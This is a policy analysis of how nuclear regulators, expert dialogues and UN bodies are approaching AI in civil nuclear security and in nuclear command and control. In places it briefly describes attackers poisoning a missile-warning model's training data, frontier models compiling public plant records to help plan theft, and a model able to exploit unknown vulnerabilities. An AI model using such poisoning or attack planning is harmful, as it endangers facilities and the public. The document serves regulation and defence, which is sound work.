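In March 2022 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up an informal group on new technologies, according to the CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. Their joint paper on AI came out two and a half years later. By comparison, the IAEA's revised guidance on the computer security of control systems will have taken about seven years from its first technical meeting to publication.

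The group had several advantages. Four staff members were the paper's principal authors, and only three agencies had to approve it, rather than dozens of governments. The three countries are allies, so disputes over Ukraine or Iran did not hold up the text. The agencies also had other work in common, and ONR reports that in March 2024 they agreed to cooperate on assessing new reactor designs.

The paper was also easier to agree on because it is not binding. The three agencies state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that if one of them accepts an AI system, the others do not have to. An agreement among a small group also has limited reach, because suppliers and operators in other countries can ignore it, and governments that had no part in the drafting may resist the same wording at the IAEA.

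### How the three regulators sort AI uses

CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts AI systems into four regions according to how much harm a failure could do and how far the software acts without a person. The regulators' examples mostly concern safety, so the last column of the table adds hypothetical examples from nuclear security.

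| Region | Effect of a failure | Role of people | Regulators' comment or example | Hypothetical security use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Decide, with the software's help | Operators may have more flexibility | Searching old incident reports for a training course |
| 2 | Little or none | Supervise, or do not intervene | Operators must keep the model up to date | Opening the door of an office canteen |
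| 3 | Serious | Can check the output before anyone acts on it | Help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Reporting an employee's unusual logins to an official |
| 4 | Serious | May have too little time to check | Control and protection of a reactor | Opening the door of a plutonium store |

In region 4, the software has to work properly, or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails. The regulators accept that some failures would be so serious that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI.

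A use of AI can also look less dangerous than it is. In one of their examples, software analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the safety systems have to respond more often than they should. Software that schedules camera repairs could weaken a plant's security in the same indirect way.

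The regulators do not define the boundaries between regions or say how to measure the risk. An operator could therefore place its staff-monitoring software in region 1 because a person makes the final decision, while an inspector places it in region 3 because a missed insider could steal plutonium.

### People, lifecycle and safety cases

On human factors, the regulators' main concern is misplaced trust. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional control circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but many AI systems give them little information about how they produced an output. Some people will constantly second-guess such a system, while others will assume it is always right, which makes their checks useless. The regulators want operators to decide in advance how a person will recognise that the AI has failed and take control, and when control can return to the AI. They also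 suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for staff whose jobs AI supports.

Lifecycle management means controlling the software from design to end of use. The data a system processes in service may gradually diverge from its training data, and retraining can introduce new biases. Moving a system to a new location carries a similar risk. The regulators give the example of a fire-detection camera that works in an auxiliary building, which the operator wants to reuse in a room with safety equipment, where conditions differ. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) adds that not every change requires full revalidation, so operators need a method for judging which changes do.

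A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough. The three regulators found this argument hard to make for AI because they knew of no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail, and they thought testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems. They recommend using conventional systems around the AI to limit what it can do, so that even its worst output is harmless. They also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not be AI.

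Research that ONR published in April 2026 found no suitable way so far to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. However, ONR sees signs that careful system design may make an adequate case possible in some applications.

### What the paper says about security

The regulators intend their principles for both safety and security, but they devote only a few paragraphs to security. They warn that an attacker could exploit a system's training data, and that many AI systems contain data, software or hardware from outside sources. AI systems probably give attackers more points of entry than ordinary software does. For practical advice, the regulators refer developers to general guidelines on secure AI development that cybersecurity agencies from several countries helped write.

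A footnote in the paper excludes attackers who use AI to break into a plant's computers. The paper mentions privacy and non-discrimination in one sentence, as examples of what AI ethics covers, and does not discuss software that screens employees or controls a gate. It offers good questions for a security regulator to put to a supplier, but it does not set an acceptable error rate or give employees a right of complaint.

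### No binding rules so far

None of the three regulators appears to have turned the paper into binding requirements. All three consider their general rules largely adequate for AI, so an operator that installs AI already has legal duties, even though the rules seldom mention it.

In the United States, a review for the NRC of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides found potential gaps in 71 of the guides. A staff working group then compared nine ways to respond. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the group preferred various forms of guidance and rated new regulations among the less desirable options. The group also acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and evaluators cannot easily tell whether an application is complete. In November 2026 the NRC still described its framework as generally sufficient.

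American security rules are changing for other reasons. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones, which set the result a plant must achieve and leave the method to the operator. Such rules could allow AI cameras without mentioning them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken protection against terrorists. As of February, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 23 November, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

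Canada replaced its Nuclear Security Regulations in autumn 2025, partly to remove barriers to new technology, and still has to update the documents that explain them (CNSC's *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026)). Baskey and Moss (2026), in *Assessment Methodology for Prioritizing Regulatory Readiness for Advanced Technologies*, ranked 30 technologies for the CNSC. They found that generative AI is a high priority with low regulatory readiness and needs targeted guidance.

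In Britain, ONR spent seven months working with other regulators and companies to examine the use of AI to find defects in X-ray images of welds and to sort or measure nuclear waste. It found no fundamental conflict with existing law, but its report is not a formal regulatory position. ONR is preparing more training for inspectors and a handbook on running such exercises.

Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, according to NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The NRC uses both terms for the same technologies, but other governments may take "super intelligence" to mean something far more powerful than a camera that recognises faces. Any joint text with the NRC therefore now needs to define the term.

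### A mock review at the Nuclear Energy Agency

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a regulatory laboratory, RegLab, in which regulators, operators and developers examine a technology together before anyone applies for permission to use it. An initial pilot looked at human oversight of AI that plans maintenance or writes safety documents, according to NEA (2025). The first full cycle, from August to October 2025, examined AI that monitors data from many sensors in a power plant and reports unusual behaviour. The participants wanted to see whether such a system could detect faults early, help schedule maintenance, and justify running a plant closer to its operating limits.

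They wrote a mock case for the system, covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and tested it in two workshops. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists supporting organisations that include regulators from Canada, France, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States, and a South Korean research institute, but none from Russia, China or India.

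Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reported the findings on 22 April 2026. Participants agreed that an AI system should be able to explain its output, but that an explanation is not enough for decisions with serious consequences. For those, they wanted independent barriers as well, such as a physics model or fixed rule that must confirm the AI's result. They also asked for independent checks of the training data and tight limits to keep the system from operating in conditions it was not trained for.

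Participants saw inspectors' live access to plant data as useful but worried that it could shift some legal responsibility to the regulator. If the inspector and the operator both missed a fault, the operator might argue that the regulator shared responsibility for it.

The finding about independent barriers applies well to security, because software that detects intruders on a computer network also looks for departures from normal behaviour. But unlike a worn pump, an intruder tries to hide. NEA's summary of the findings does not mention theft or sabotage, although security was part of the mock case. The exercise also involved no real plant and no decision that anyone could challenge. Participants' praise for the format suggests that it helped them understand each other, but it cannot show that they would have made the right decision.

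The report recommends working groups to develop good practice on testing AI, setting limits on its use and training staff. A second cycle has since held a workshop in South Korea but has not yet published its report, according to NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026). A convener could adapt the method for a security exercise by having one team play the attacker.

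### Two larger meetings in 2026

Senior regulators from many more countries met at the IAEA's *International Conference on Effective Nuclear and Radiation Regulatory Systems* in Vienna from 27 to 30 April 2026. The conference appears to have produced no agreed conclusions on AI. VCDNP's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2026) describes a side event where Rodney Busquim e Silva, from the IAEA's nuclear security division, said that regulators would struggle to keep up with AI, especially in licensing. Sean Belyea of the CNSC warned that AI can introduce new and unpredictable failures. He suggested that plants could use AI to improve their emergency plans without installing it on site.

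The IAEA and NEA held a workshop on AI and robotics at La Hague, France, from 28 to 30 September. SNETP's *IAEA-NEA Joint Workshop on Safety Considerations in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists design, operation and regulatory oversight among the planned subjects. No report of the results seems to be available yet. The workshop was about safety, though La Hague would also have been a good place to discuss theft because it is a reprocessing site that stores large amounts of separated plutonium. The workshop started from an IAEA safety standard that requires designers to assess how to divide functions between people and automated systems. Security regulators could adopt that requirement almost unchanged.

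### What ISO and IEC standards can supply

The three-regulator paper lists several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, which would help a forum whose members use different words. ISO/IEC 5338 describes processes for managing an AI system throughout its life. For nuclear plants, IEC 62645 sets cybersecurity requirements and IEC 60880 covers the software in the most important safety systems, though neither was written for machine learning.

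With these standards, an operator can require a supplier in another country to keep records of its training data and report changes to a model. This helps a regulator that has no power to inspect the supplier. A certificate can show that the supplier followed an orderly process, but not that a camera will recognise an intruder under the conditions at a particular site, such as rain.

Standards also cannot determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable at a gate, or who should hear complaints. In 2024, the three regulators thought that AI standards specific to the nuclear industry were unlikely in the near future. The NRC's working group listed relying on consensus AI standards among its less desirable options, and the earlier review found that existing standards do not readily fill the gaps. For now, regulators would do better to use standards for vocabulary and record-keeping, and set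 the limits themselves.

### One rule from principle to practice

A hypothetical rule for gates with face-recognition software reads, "a person must review every AI alarm before access is refused." An alarm here means the software finds no match between a face and the photograph on the pass.

Existing rules may not require this review. One of the gaps found for the NRC is "implied manual actions", presumably tasks that a rule expects a person to do without saying so. If a rule says only that the operator must confirm identities, the operator could replace the guard with software and still comply. The new rule would become more specific at each level:

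| Text | Hypothetical wording |
|---|---|
| Shared principle | People should make the decision to refuse access, and should be able to explain it. |
| National regulation | An operator must not refuse a person access because of an automated alarm until a trained and authorised employee has reviewed the alarm and recorded the reasons. A delay of more than ten minutes counts as a refusal. |
| Licence condition | At Gates 1 to 4, the door stays locked after an alarm. A guard compares the person with the stored photograph and checks a second proof of identity. The operator keeps each record for three years, tests the guards every month, and obtains approval before changing the alarm threshold. The site's emergency plan sets out how to admit responders if the software fails. |

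Diplomats could agree on the first text without deciding anything about gates. The regulation creates the duty, and the ten-minute limit prevents an operator from leaving an employee outside a locked door all morning without recording a refusal. The licence condition suits one site and would probably be wrong for another.

An inspector would first compare the gate's log of alarms with the guards' records to see whether each refusal followed a review. They would also ask for training records, staffing rosters, the software version and every change to its settings. Guards should be able to show that they have the authority to overrule the software and that nobody has punished them for doing so. The inspector should also watch a busy shift, because nobody can tell from the log whether a guard looked at the person's face.

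Suppose 2,000 employees arrive between seven and eight in the morning and the software wrongly rejects 2% of them, setting off 40 alarms. A proper check takes three minutes, so one guard would need two hours. The guard starts spending 15 seconds on each alarm, but the log still shows 40 alarms and 40 reviews, so the operator has complied with the rule on paper.

A guard who fears blame for letting in an intruder may confirm every alarm and lock out 40 innocent people. An inspector can detect this from the records, because almost all alarms at a gate are false and a careful guard would overrule most of them. A guard worried about the queue may instead let everyone through. Because this is the right decision on nearly every day of the year, the records would look just like those of a careful guard.

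The regulator can find out whether guards would stop an intruder only by testing them, for example by sending people to the gate with someone else's pass. Canada already tests its plants' defences with simulated attacks, so this would be a small addition. A single successful exercise would prove little, because even if the guards stopped all 20 test intruders, they could still be missing up to about 14% of real ones, at the usual 95% confidence level.

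The operator could also reduce the number of alarms by making the software less strict. With four alarms an hour, the guard has time to review each one properly, but the software may accept more intruders, and the rule does not cover people it accepts. The licence condition therefore restricts changes to the threshold. In ONR's weld example, a radiographer would review every image in which the software finds an unacceptable defect and periodically check some of those it has cleared. Guards could likewise check a random sample of the people the software lets in.

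Some regulators would object to the rule itself. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator, and a tired guard may be less accurate than the software. These regulators would rather set limits on wrongful refusals and wrongful admissions and let the operator decide how to meet them. That works for refusals, which are common enough to count. But real intruders are so rare that an operator could go decades without learning its true rate of wrongful admissions, so regulators should rely on regular tests with people posing as intruders. Human review of refusals is still worth having, even if it doesn't stop thieves, because it gives the employee someone who can correct a mistake on the spot.

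## Expert dialogues between AI developers and the nuclear sector

A regulator can test the pass checks at a site's gate, but it cannot easily find out what an attacker could learn from a newly released AI model. AI developers know their models best but usually have no seat on the IAEA's committees. Several non-governmental organisations therefore hold expert dialogues, unofficial meetings where developers, regulators, operators and researchers can compare what they know. Only some of these meetings have included the companies that build frontier models.

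### What unofficial meetings can do

Most of these dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what someone said but not who said it. A regulator can admit to not understanding a model, and a developer can admit that a safeguard often fails, without either remark becoming an official position. The organiser also chooses the guests, so a research institute can invite AI developers, who could not register on their own for the IAEA's technical meeting of October 2025.

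Unofficial meetings can also continue when governments are barely speaking. China and the United States jointly built a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, but strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). On 28 and 29 July 2026, experts from both countries met at the centre for a dialogue that NTI runs with two Chinese organisations. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, reports that the experts agreed that people must stay involved in all decisions about AI inside nuclear facilities, that the IAEA needs the money and authority to govern AI in nuclear security, and that states with growing nuclear programmes should make AI safety training a priority.

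The point about the IAEA goes well beyond what its member states have agreed to, since the agency provides security services only on request. Experts can propose this because they do not have to defend it in a vote, but they cannot put it into effect. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) describes a smaller meeting in Vienna in December 2025, where American and Chinese non-governmental experts recommended best-practice guidelines for AI in the design and operation of nuclear facilities. A regulator, an industry body or the IAEA would have to adopt such guidelines.

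### The 2025 meetings of the Vienna Center and the Frontier Model Forum

VCDNP, a research institute in Vienna, and the Frontier Model Forum made the most direct attempt to connect the AI and nuclear fields. The Forum is a non-profit founded in 2023. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists 2025 board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers held virtual meetings in July and October 2025 and consulted experts individually and in groups, then held a half-day meeting in Vienna on 2 December.

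Case Lackner and Kara, who wrote the report on the series, list three questions that guided it:

1. Which abilities of frontier models would most help someone who plans to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility?
2. What does a risk assessment for nuclear security need that one for cybersecurity or other infrastructure does not?
3. Which countermeasures would work best, and who is able to carry them out?

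The organisers limited the scope to theft of the material most directly usable in a nuclear device, such as two kilograms of plutonium, and to sabotage with severe radiological consequences. Because obtaining such material is the main obstacle for a terrorist group, the participants could discuss protecting it without discussing how weapons work. This cleverly avoided the secrecy that had discouraged AI companies from taking up the subject.

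The organisers kept the scope of the series narrow. They excluded radioactive sources and the weaknesses of AI systems that plants themselves install, such as those used for face recognition at gates or for monitoring staff.

Participants thought the main added risk was that frontier models can gather and combine large amounts of public information. The nuclear industry publishes a great deal, for example in licence applications and environmental studies. Until recently, most people with bad intentions could not have made much use of this material because it was too large and too technical. Participants expected AI to help more with preparing an attack than with carrying it out, and attackers would probably still have to enter the most dangerous facilities in person.

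Experts disagreed about how much of the risk from AI is new. Some pointed out that software could sift large amounts of data before the latest models existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, published in January 2026, calls frontier AI a possible "accelerant" of existing threats and treats its list of worrying AI abilities as preliminary.

Who should act depends on how much new AI models add to what older tools can already do. If older tools are nearly as good, restricting new models will achieve little, and regulators should concentrate on the information they publish. If each new model adds a lot, testing before release becomes more important. Discussion alone is unlikely to settle this, but researchers could run an experiment using a fictional plant with fictional public records. They could give some volunteers the newest model and others only older tools,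 then have security experts compare the results in private.

Participants expected most of the burden to fall on the nuclear side. The Forum gives the further reason that the main obstacle to nuclear theft is getting to the material, so testing a plant's defences may achieve more than testing a model. In biology, by contrast, a developer can identify some knowledge that is dangerous in itself and train a model to withhold it. The Forum adds that secrecy prevents companies from designing realistic tests or deciding what level of ability should count as dangerous.

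Case Lackner and Kara ask developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive matters. They ask regulators and operators to do much more, including strengthening computer security, changing how they check suppliers and training staff to recognise AI-assisted deception. They also suggest that states may need to reconsider how much they publish about nuclear facilities. People who live near a plant would then lose access to some of that information, and the report does not mention anyone who represented them.

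The December meeting ended with a panel of speakers from the IAEA, INTERPOL, an Austrian research institute and the Forum. According to VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025), the panellists wanted a common vocabulary and more dialogue among the groups concerned. One suggestion was that governments could use their funding to enforce rules that make AI systems traceable and explainable, which would give them some influence over developers who hold no nuclear licence.

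### The search for a standing channel

Case Lackner and Kara wanted their proposed informal meetings to become a standing channel, organised by civil society groups with links to both sides. A year later, several arrangements come close, but none seems to match that proposal exactly.

Frontier Model Forum members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities of their models, including nuclear ones. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had used the agreement successfully. The Forum planned to try it with other AI companies next and to add channels to governments "as needed". Nuclear plant operators therefore had no direct access to these warnings.

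The Frontier Model Forum also has a working group on nuclear risks that consults outside specialists, as its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes. The group could develop as the Forum's work on biology has, where bi-monthly meetings with biosafety experts helped the Forum write three briefs. The Forum's *Publications*, which lists material up to the end of July 2026, includes five issue briefs on biology but only the January update on nuclear security. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because the Forum publishes nuclear material only after careful review and may be keeping some of it private.

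Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories on software that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The software was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic has used it on conversations with its Claude models. The company planned to share the approach with the Forum. This is a more tangible result than most dialogues achieve, but the work concerns dangerous nuclear knowledge rather than the protection of a particular plant. Regulators in most countries also have no frontier developer nearby to work with.

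The Asilomar Process of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) may be the closest thing to a standing channel between AI developers and the nuclear sector. It began with a conference in California on 8 and 9 April 2026, whose programme appears in CNS's *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026). More than 100 experts attended, including people from frontier AI companies, US national laboratories and several foreign ministries, according to CNS (2026). CNS has since published principles for governing AI in nuclear and biological security, and wants the process to become a sustained dialogue. The process covers both nuclear and biological weapons, which leaves less room for the security of civil nuclear plants.

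*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the day before that conference opened, Anthropic announced it was restricting access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown security vulnerabilities. Most plant security managers presumably learned of this from the news. With a standing channel to the company, they could at least have asked its engineers which kinds of equipment to check first.

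In June 2025, the G7-led Global Partnership, whose 31 members fund work against weapons of mass destruction, met technology companies and weapons specialists in England. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) describes earlier efforts as "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc" and recommends a lasting community of experts. It also notes that secondments helped when public health and police specialists joined this field. An engineer from a nuclear regulator would probably learn more from six months at an AI company than from two video calls.

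### Dialogues among regulators and operators

VCDNP continued its own meetings with a workshop on cybersecurity and AI in Vienna on 24 and 25 June 2026. The workshop was for national regulators, operators, suppliers, international organisations, and AI professionals from outside the nuclear sector. Participants answered a survey beforehand. VCDNP reports concerns that regulators are falling behind AI developers and that nuclear security staff are falling behind attackers in their use of AI. Small groups then discussed how a regulator can give operators meaningful guidance without writing detailed rules for AI, but the published summary gives no agreed answer. In October, VCDNP held a virtual workshop on how people's interactions with AI affect insider risk.

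NTI's Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities brings together people from governments, industry, and international and civil society organisations. According to NTI (2024), it prepared ideas for the Nuclear Security Summits from 2012 to 2016 and tried to keep leaders interested in nuclear security after the summits ended. Without the summits, the Dialogue had no obvious recipient for its proposals.

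At the July 2025 meeting of NTI's Dialogue in Addis Ababa, participants worked on proposals for revising NSS 13 and discussed the April 2027 conference on the amended Physical Protection Convention, which became the subject of a later meeting. AI was only one of the new risks listed, along with cyberattacks and war. In a poll, many participants expressed concern that nuclear terrorism could occur within five years, at a level NTI called surprisingly high. NTI's summary does not mention any AI developers attending, so the Dialogue is better suited to getting AI into official texts than to finding out what the models can do.

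The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) works mostly with the people who run security at facilities. For its first AI workshop, in February 2024, it offered up to 60 places and encouraged commercial AI companies to attend, according to WINS's *Introduction to the Role of Artificial Intelligence*. An online workshop that December added legal and ethical questions. The presentations WINS lists for it include one from the Mochovce power plant in Slovakia and one on the AI principles that the Canadian, British and American regulators had published three months earlier.

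The latest of these workshops, on advanced technology in cybersecurity, drew 47 delegates to Vienna in February 2026. WINS's *International Best Practices Workshop on the Role of Advanced Technologies* lists operators, digital suppliers, regulators, academics and the IAEA among the groups represented. Delegates studied real uses of the technology and were supposed to identify steps they could take at home. WINS did not ask them to agree on a common text, so any results would appear in the delegates' own plants, where outsiders cannot easily see them. An assessment published by NTI (2025) calls WINS a "bright spot" and credits it with a growing membership and many publications and partnerships.

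### Industry money, closed doors and absent developers

The Frontier Model Forum's funding of the 2025 series created an obvious conflict of interest, since AI companies pay for the Forum through membership fees and oversee it through its board (*Our mission*). At the December panel, VCDNP introduced Kara, one of the report's two authors, as the Forum's AI Safety Manager. The report discloses the funding and describes the research as independent, but its note on Kara mentions only work "in the AI industry".

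VCDNP's October 2025 workshop on AI and networked devices is a partial check on the report's conclusions because Canada's foreign ministry paid for it. Its experts also discussed their initial conclusions with national regulators from four continents. Lackner and Zarka likewise concluded that publicly available models help even unsophisticated attackers, and that nuclear facilities cannot eliminate the risk and need strong controls of their own. However, Lackner co-wrote both reports, so the second is not fully independent confirmation. A convener can accept money from companies but should not let their employees write the conclusions about who has to do what.

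Closed sessions are harder to judge. Critics can object that nobody outside the room knows who spoke or whether the published summary is fair. The usual reply is that participants need confidentiality to speak candidly. A nuclear operator will not describe a weakness, and an AI company will not describe a failed safeguard, if the remark may be published under its name. If the discussion covers how AI might help attackers, a full transcript could also give them useful information.

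The reply is a good reason to withhold names and technical details, but not to withhold how many people took part or how many disagreed. Case Lackner and Kara write that "some experts" doubted how much the newest models add, which could mean two people or half the group. Anonymous voting, which WINS uses at its workshops, would let an organiser publish the numbers without identifying anyone. The organiser could also print a dissenting opinion, and name the participating organisations if they consent.

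Even a candid dialogue can achieve less when some developers are absent. Some Forum members have released open-weight models, but all six are American companies or belong to one. Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open-weight models, were not on the board. The Forum also requires members to show a record of safety work, so the developers most in need of advice may not qualify. Participants at the Wilton Park meeting worried that small start-ups may not know their products could be misused in this way. The US–China dialogue would be a natural place for Chinese developers, but NTI describes its participants as coming from research centres and technical institutes.

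### Telling a useful dialogue from a talking shop

Companies held Nuclear Industry Summits alongside the Nuclear Security Summits and made pledges there that "appear forgotten", according to an assessment NTI published in 2025. To avoid this, a convener should write down what each participant offers to do and begin the next meeting by asking whether they have done it. If nobody has done anything by the third meeting, the convener has good reason to end the dialogue.

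It also helps to decide beforehand who will use the results. For the Global Dialogue, the users are the drafters of NSS 13, whose text the IAEA's guidance committee is due to review in the first half of 2027. NTI could publish its proposals on AI before then, so that anyone could compare them with the draft. Similar wording would not prove that the Dialogue was responsible, because governments may have made the same proposals. But if none of the proposals appear, NTI should ask the drafters why.

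The quality of the disagreement is another sign, because people who know each other's fields better should be able to replace a vague dispute with a question they can test. The Forum has said it may develop shared threat scenarios and ways of testing models without using secret information. If it does, and nuclear experts outside the companies find the tests realistic, the 2025 series will have been worth holding. Calls for more dialogue and a common vocabulary, which were reasonable in the first year, would be a poor result in the third.

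A dialogue can also be useful without producing a document, because a regulator who later hears about a dangerous new model may know which engineer to phone. The convener can check this easily by asking participants a year later whether they have contacted anyone they met and how they used the answer.

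## Seeking agreement on human control of nuclear weapons at the United Nations and treaty conferences

The IAEA's security guidance covers only civil material, so governments discuss AI in nuclear command and control elsewhere. They do this mainly at the UN General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and at the review conferences of the NPT and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty). Most participants have no nuclear weapons.

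### Less time, false warnings and misplaced trust

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and officers need part of that time to confirm the attack before they tell the President. AI could analyse the sensor data faster and leave the President more time. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that Braulio Fausto, who works on disarmament at Mexico's UN mission, warned in November 2026 that fast processing could instead shorten the time for decisions, with less deliberation and fewer chances to defuse a crisis. The effect depends on how commanders use the time saved. If software cuts a five-minute analysis to one minute, the President gains four minutes to think, unless military planners make the deadline for a decision four minutes earlier.

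False warnings of missile attack happened long before modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) explains why AI could add to the danger. Developers have little data on which to train and test an AI model for missile warning, so one that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also corrupt the training data to make the model ignore a particular threat, and operators might not notice in time. Even the American practice of comparing radar with infrared data would protect less if the same AI model interpreted both, because one flaw could produce two matching false warnings.

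Petrov doubted his computer partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a model's recommendation can seem more objective than a colleague's opinion, so officers under pressure may accept it too readily.

The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. The remark concerned data analysis and does not show that software recommends when to launch. Daryl Kimball, who quotes it in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), fears that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of war plans and the decisions based on them.

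### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico submitted a draft resolution on these dangers in October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states joined as sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

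The text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, whether or not the systems contain AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming this, and affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should also voluntarily tell relevant forums how they carry out these policies, "without prejudice to national security".
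3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

"Demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only make recommendations on such matters. Paragraph 2 is also ambiguous about which states it addresses, because in the NPT "nuclear-weapon State" means only the five recognised powers. The other four nuclear-armed states could argue that the request does not concern them. They would find it harder to argue this about paragraph 1, which has no named addressee.

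The sponsors did not define human control or oversight. A machine that launched missiles by itself would clearly violate the text. But a government could claim to comply if its software reported an attack, recommended a response, and left the President four minutes to accept or refuse. A person would have made the decision, and the machine would not have initiated it on its own. Two governments could also disagree in good faith about whether anyone is overseeing software that discards sensor readings it classifies as harmless, without any officer seeing them.

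The resolution doesn't forbid AI in command systems either. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, published by a disarmament campaign group, noted this weakness but urged every state to vote in favour. Some supporters worried instead that a call for human control might seem to accept the weapons themselves. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had not voted for "a license for any use or threat of use". The sponsors responded by repeating that the requests apply only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

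### How the nine nuclear-armed states voted

None of the nine voted for the resolution. Each cast the same vote on the whole text in the committee and in the Assembly. The committee also voted separately on a preamble paragraph about AI's technical limits, where the sponsors warn that flawed or misleading outputs could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorized nuclear use. The table combines votes from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) with the Assembly votes and reasons that Mennesson and Harjani report.

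| State | AI's technical limits | Whole text | Reason, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Too little on AI's benefits |
| Britain | Against | Against | Too little on AI's benefits |
| France | Against | Against | Too little on AI's benefits |
| Russia | Against | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
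| India | Abstained | Abstained | |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Too narrow, and overlooks differences in national practice |
| Israel | Against | Against | |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | |

Pakistan was the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states to vote for the paragraph on technical limits. A sponsor seeking support from at least one of them for a future text could start from that vote.

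In the committee, all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained, as did Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection. Australia relies on it too but voted in favour, so a government can apparently support the text without damaging its alliance with the United States.

### The opponents' case

The Western objection accurately describes the text. In the preamble, the sponsors mention opportunities for AI only in disarmament, such as verifying that a state has given up its weapons. They do not consider whether AI could help an officer recognise a false alarm or keep communications working during an attack. Fausto himself acknowledged that AI could identify threats more accurately. A government that expects AI to make accidental war less likely has a reason to vote against a text that mainly lists AI's dangers.

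France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of these three governments, repeats their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" presumably extends that commitment beyond the launch order to early warning and intelligence. On paper, the three have therefore accepted most of what paragraph 1 demands, and could fairly say that the resolution adds little to their existing commitments.

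Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. A practical argument for this is that only these governments know what their systems do, and they cannot describe them to 193 delegations without helping an attacker. Pakistan's point about differences between countries is also reasonable. A state that borders its likely enemy may have far less warning of an attack than the United States, so a rule about human review that suits the United States could be unworkable for that state.

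But Russia's position would let a handful of governments decide when everyone else may discuss a danger that everyone shares, and it sets no time limit. The secrecy argument is also weaker against this resolution than it would be against a technical standard, because a state can publish a policy that no machine will decide on nuclear use without revealing anything about its radars or communications links.

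### Resolution 79/239 and what followed

The General Assembly's broader resolution on military AI helps show whether more favourable language about the technology would have changed the votes. The Assembly adopted that resolution, 79/239, on 24 December 2024 with the United States in favour, and the preamble to resolution 80/23 refers to it. The 2025 successor to resolution 79/239 called for efforts to address both the "opportunities and challenges" of the technology.

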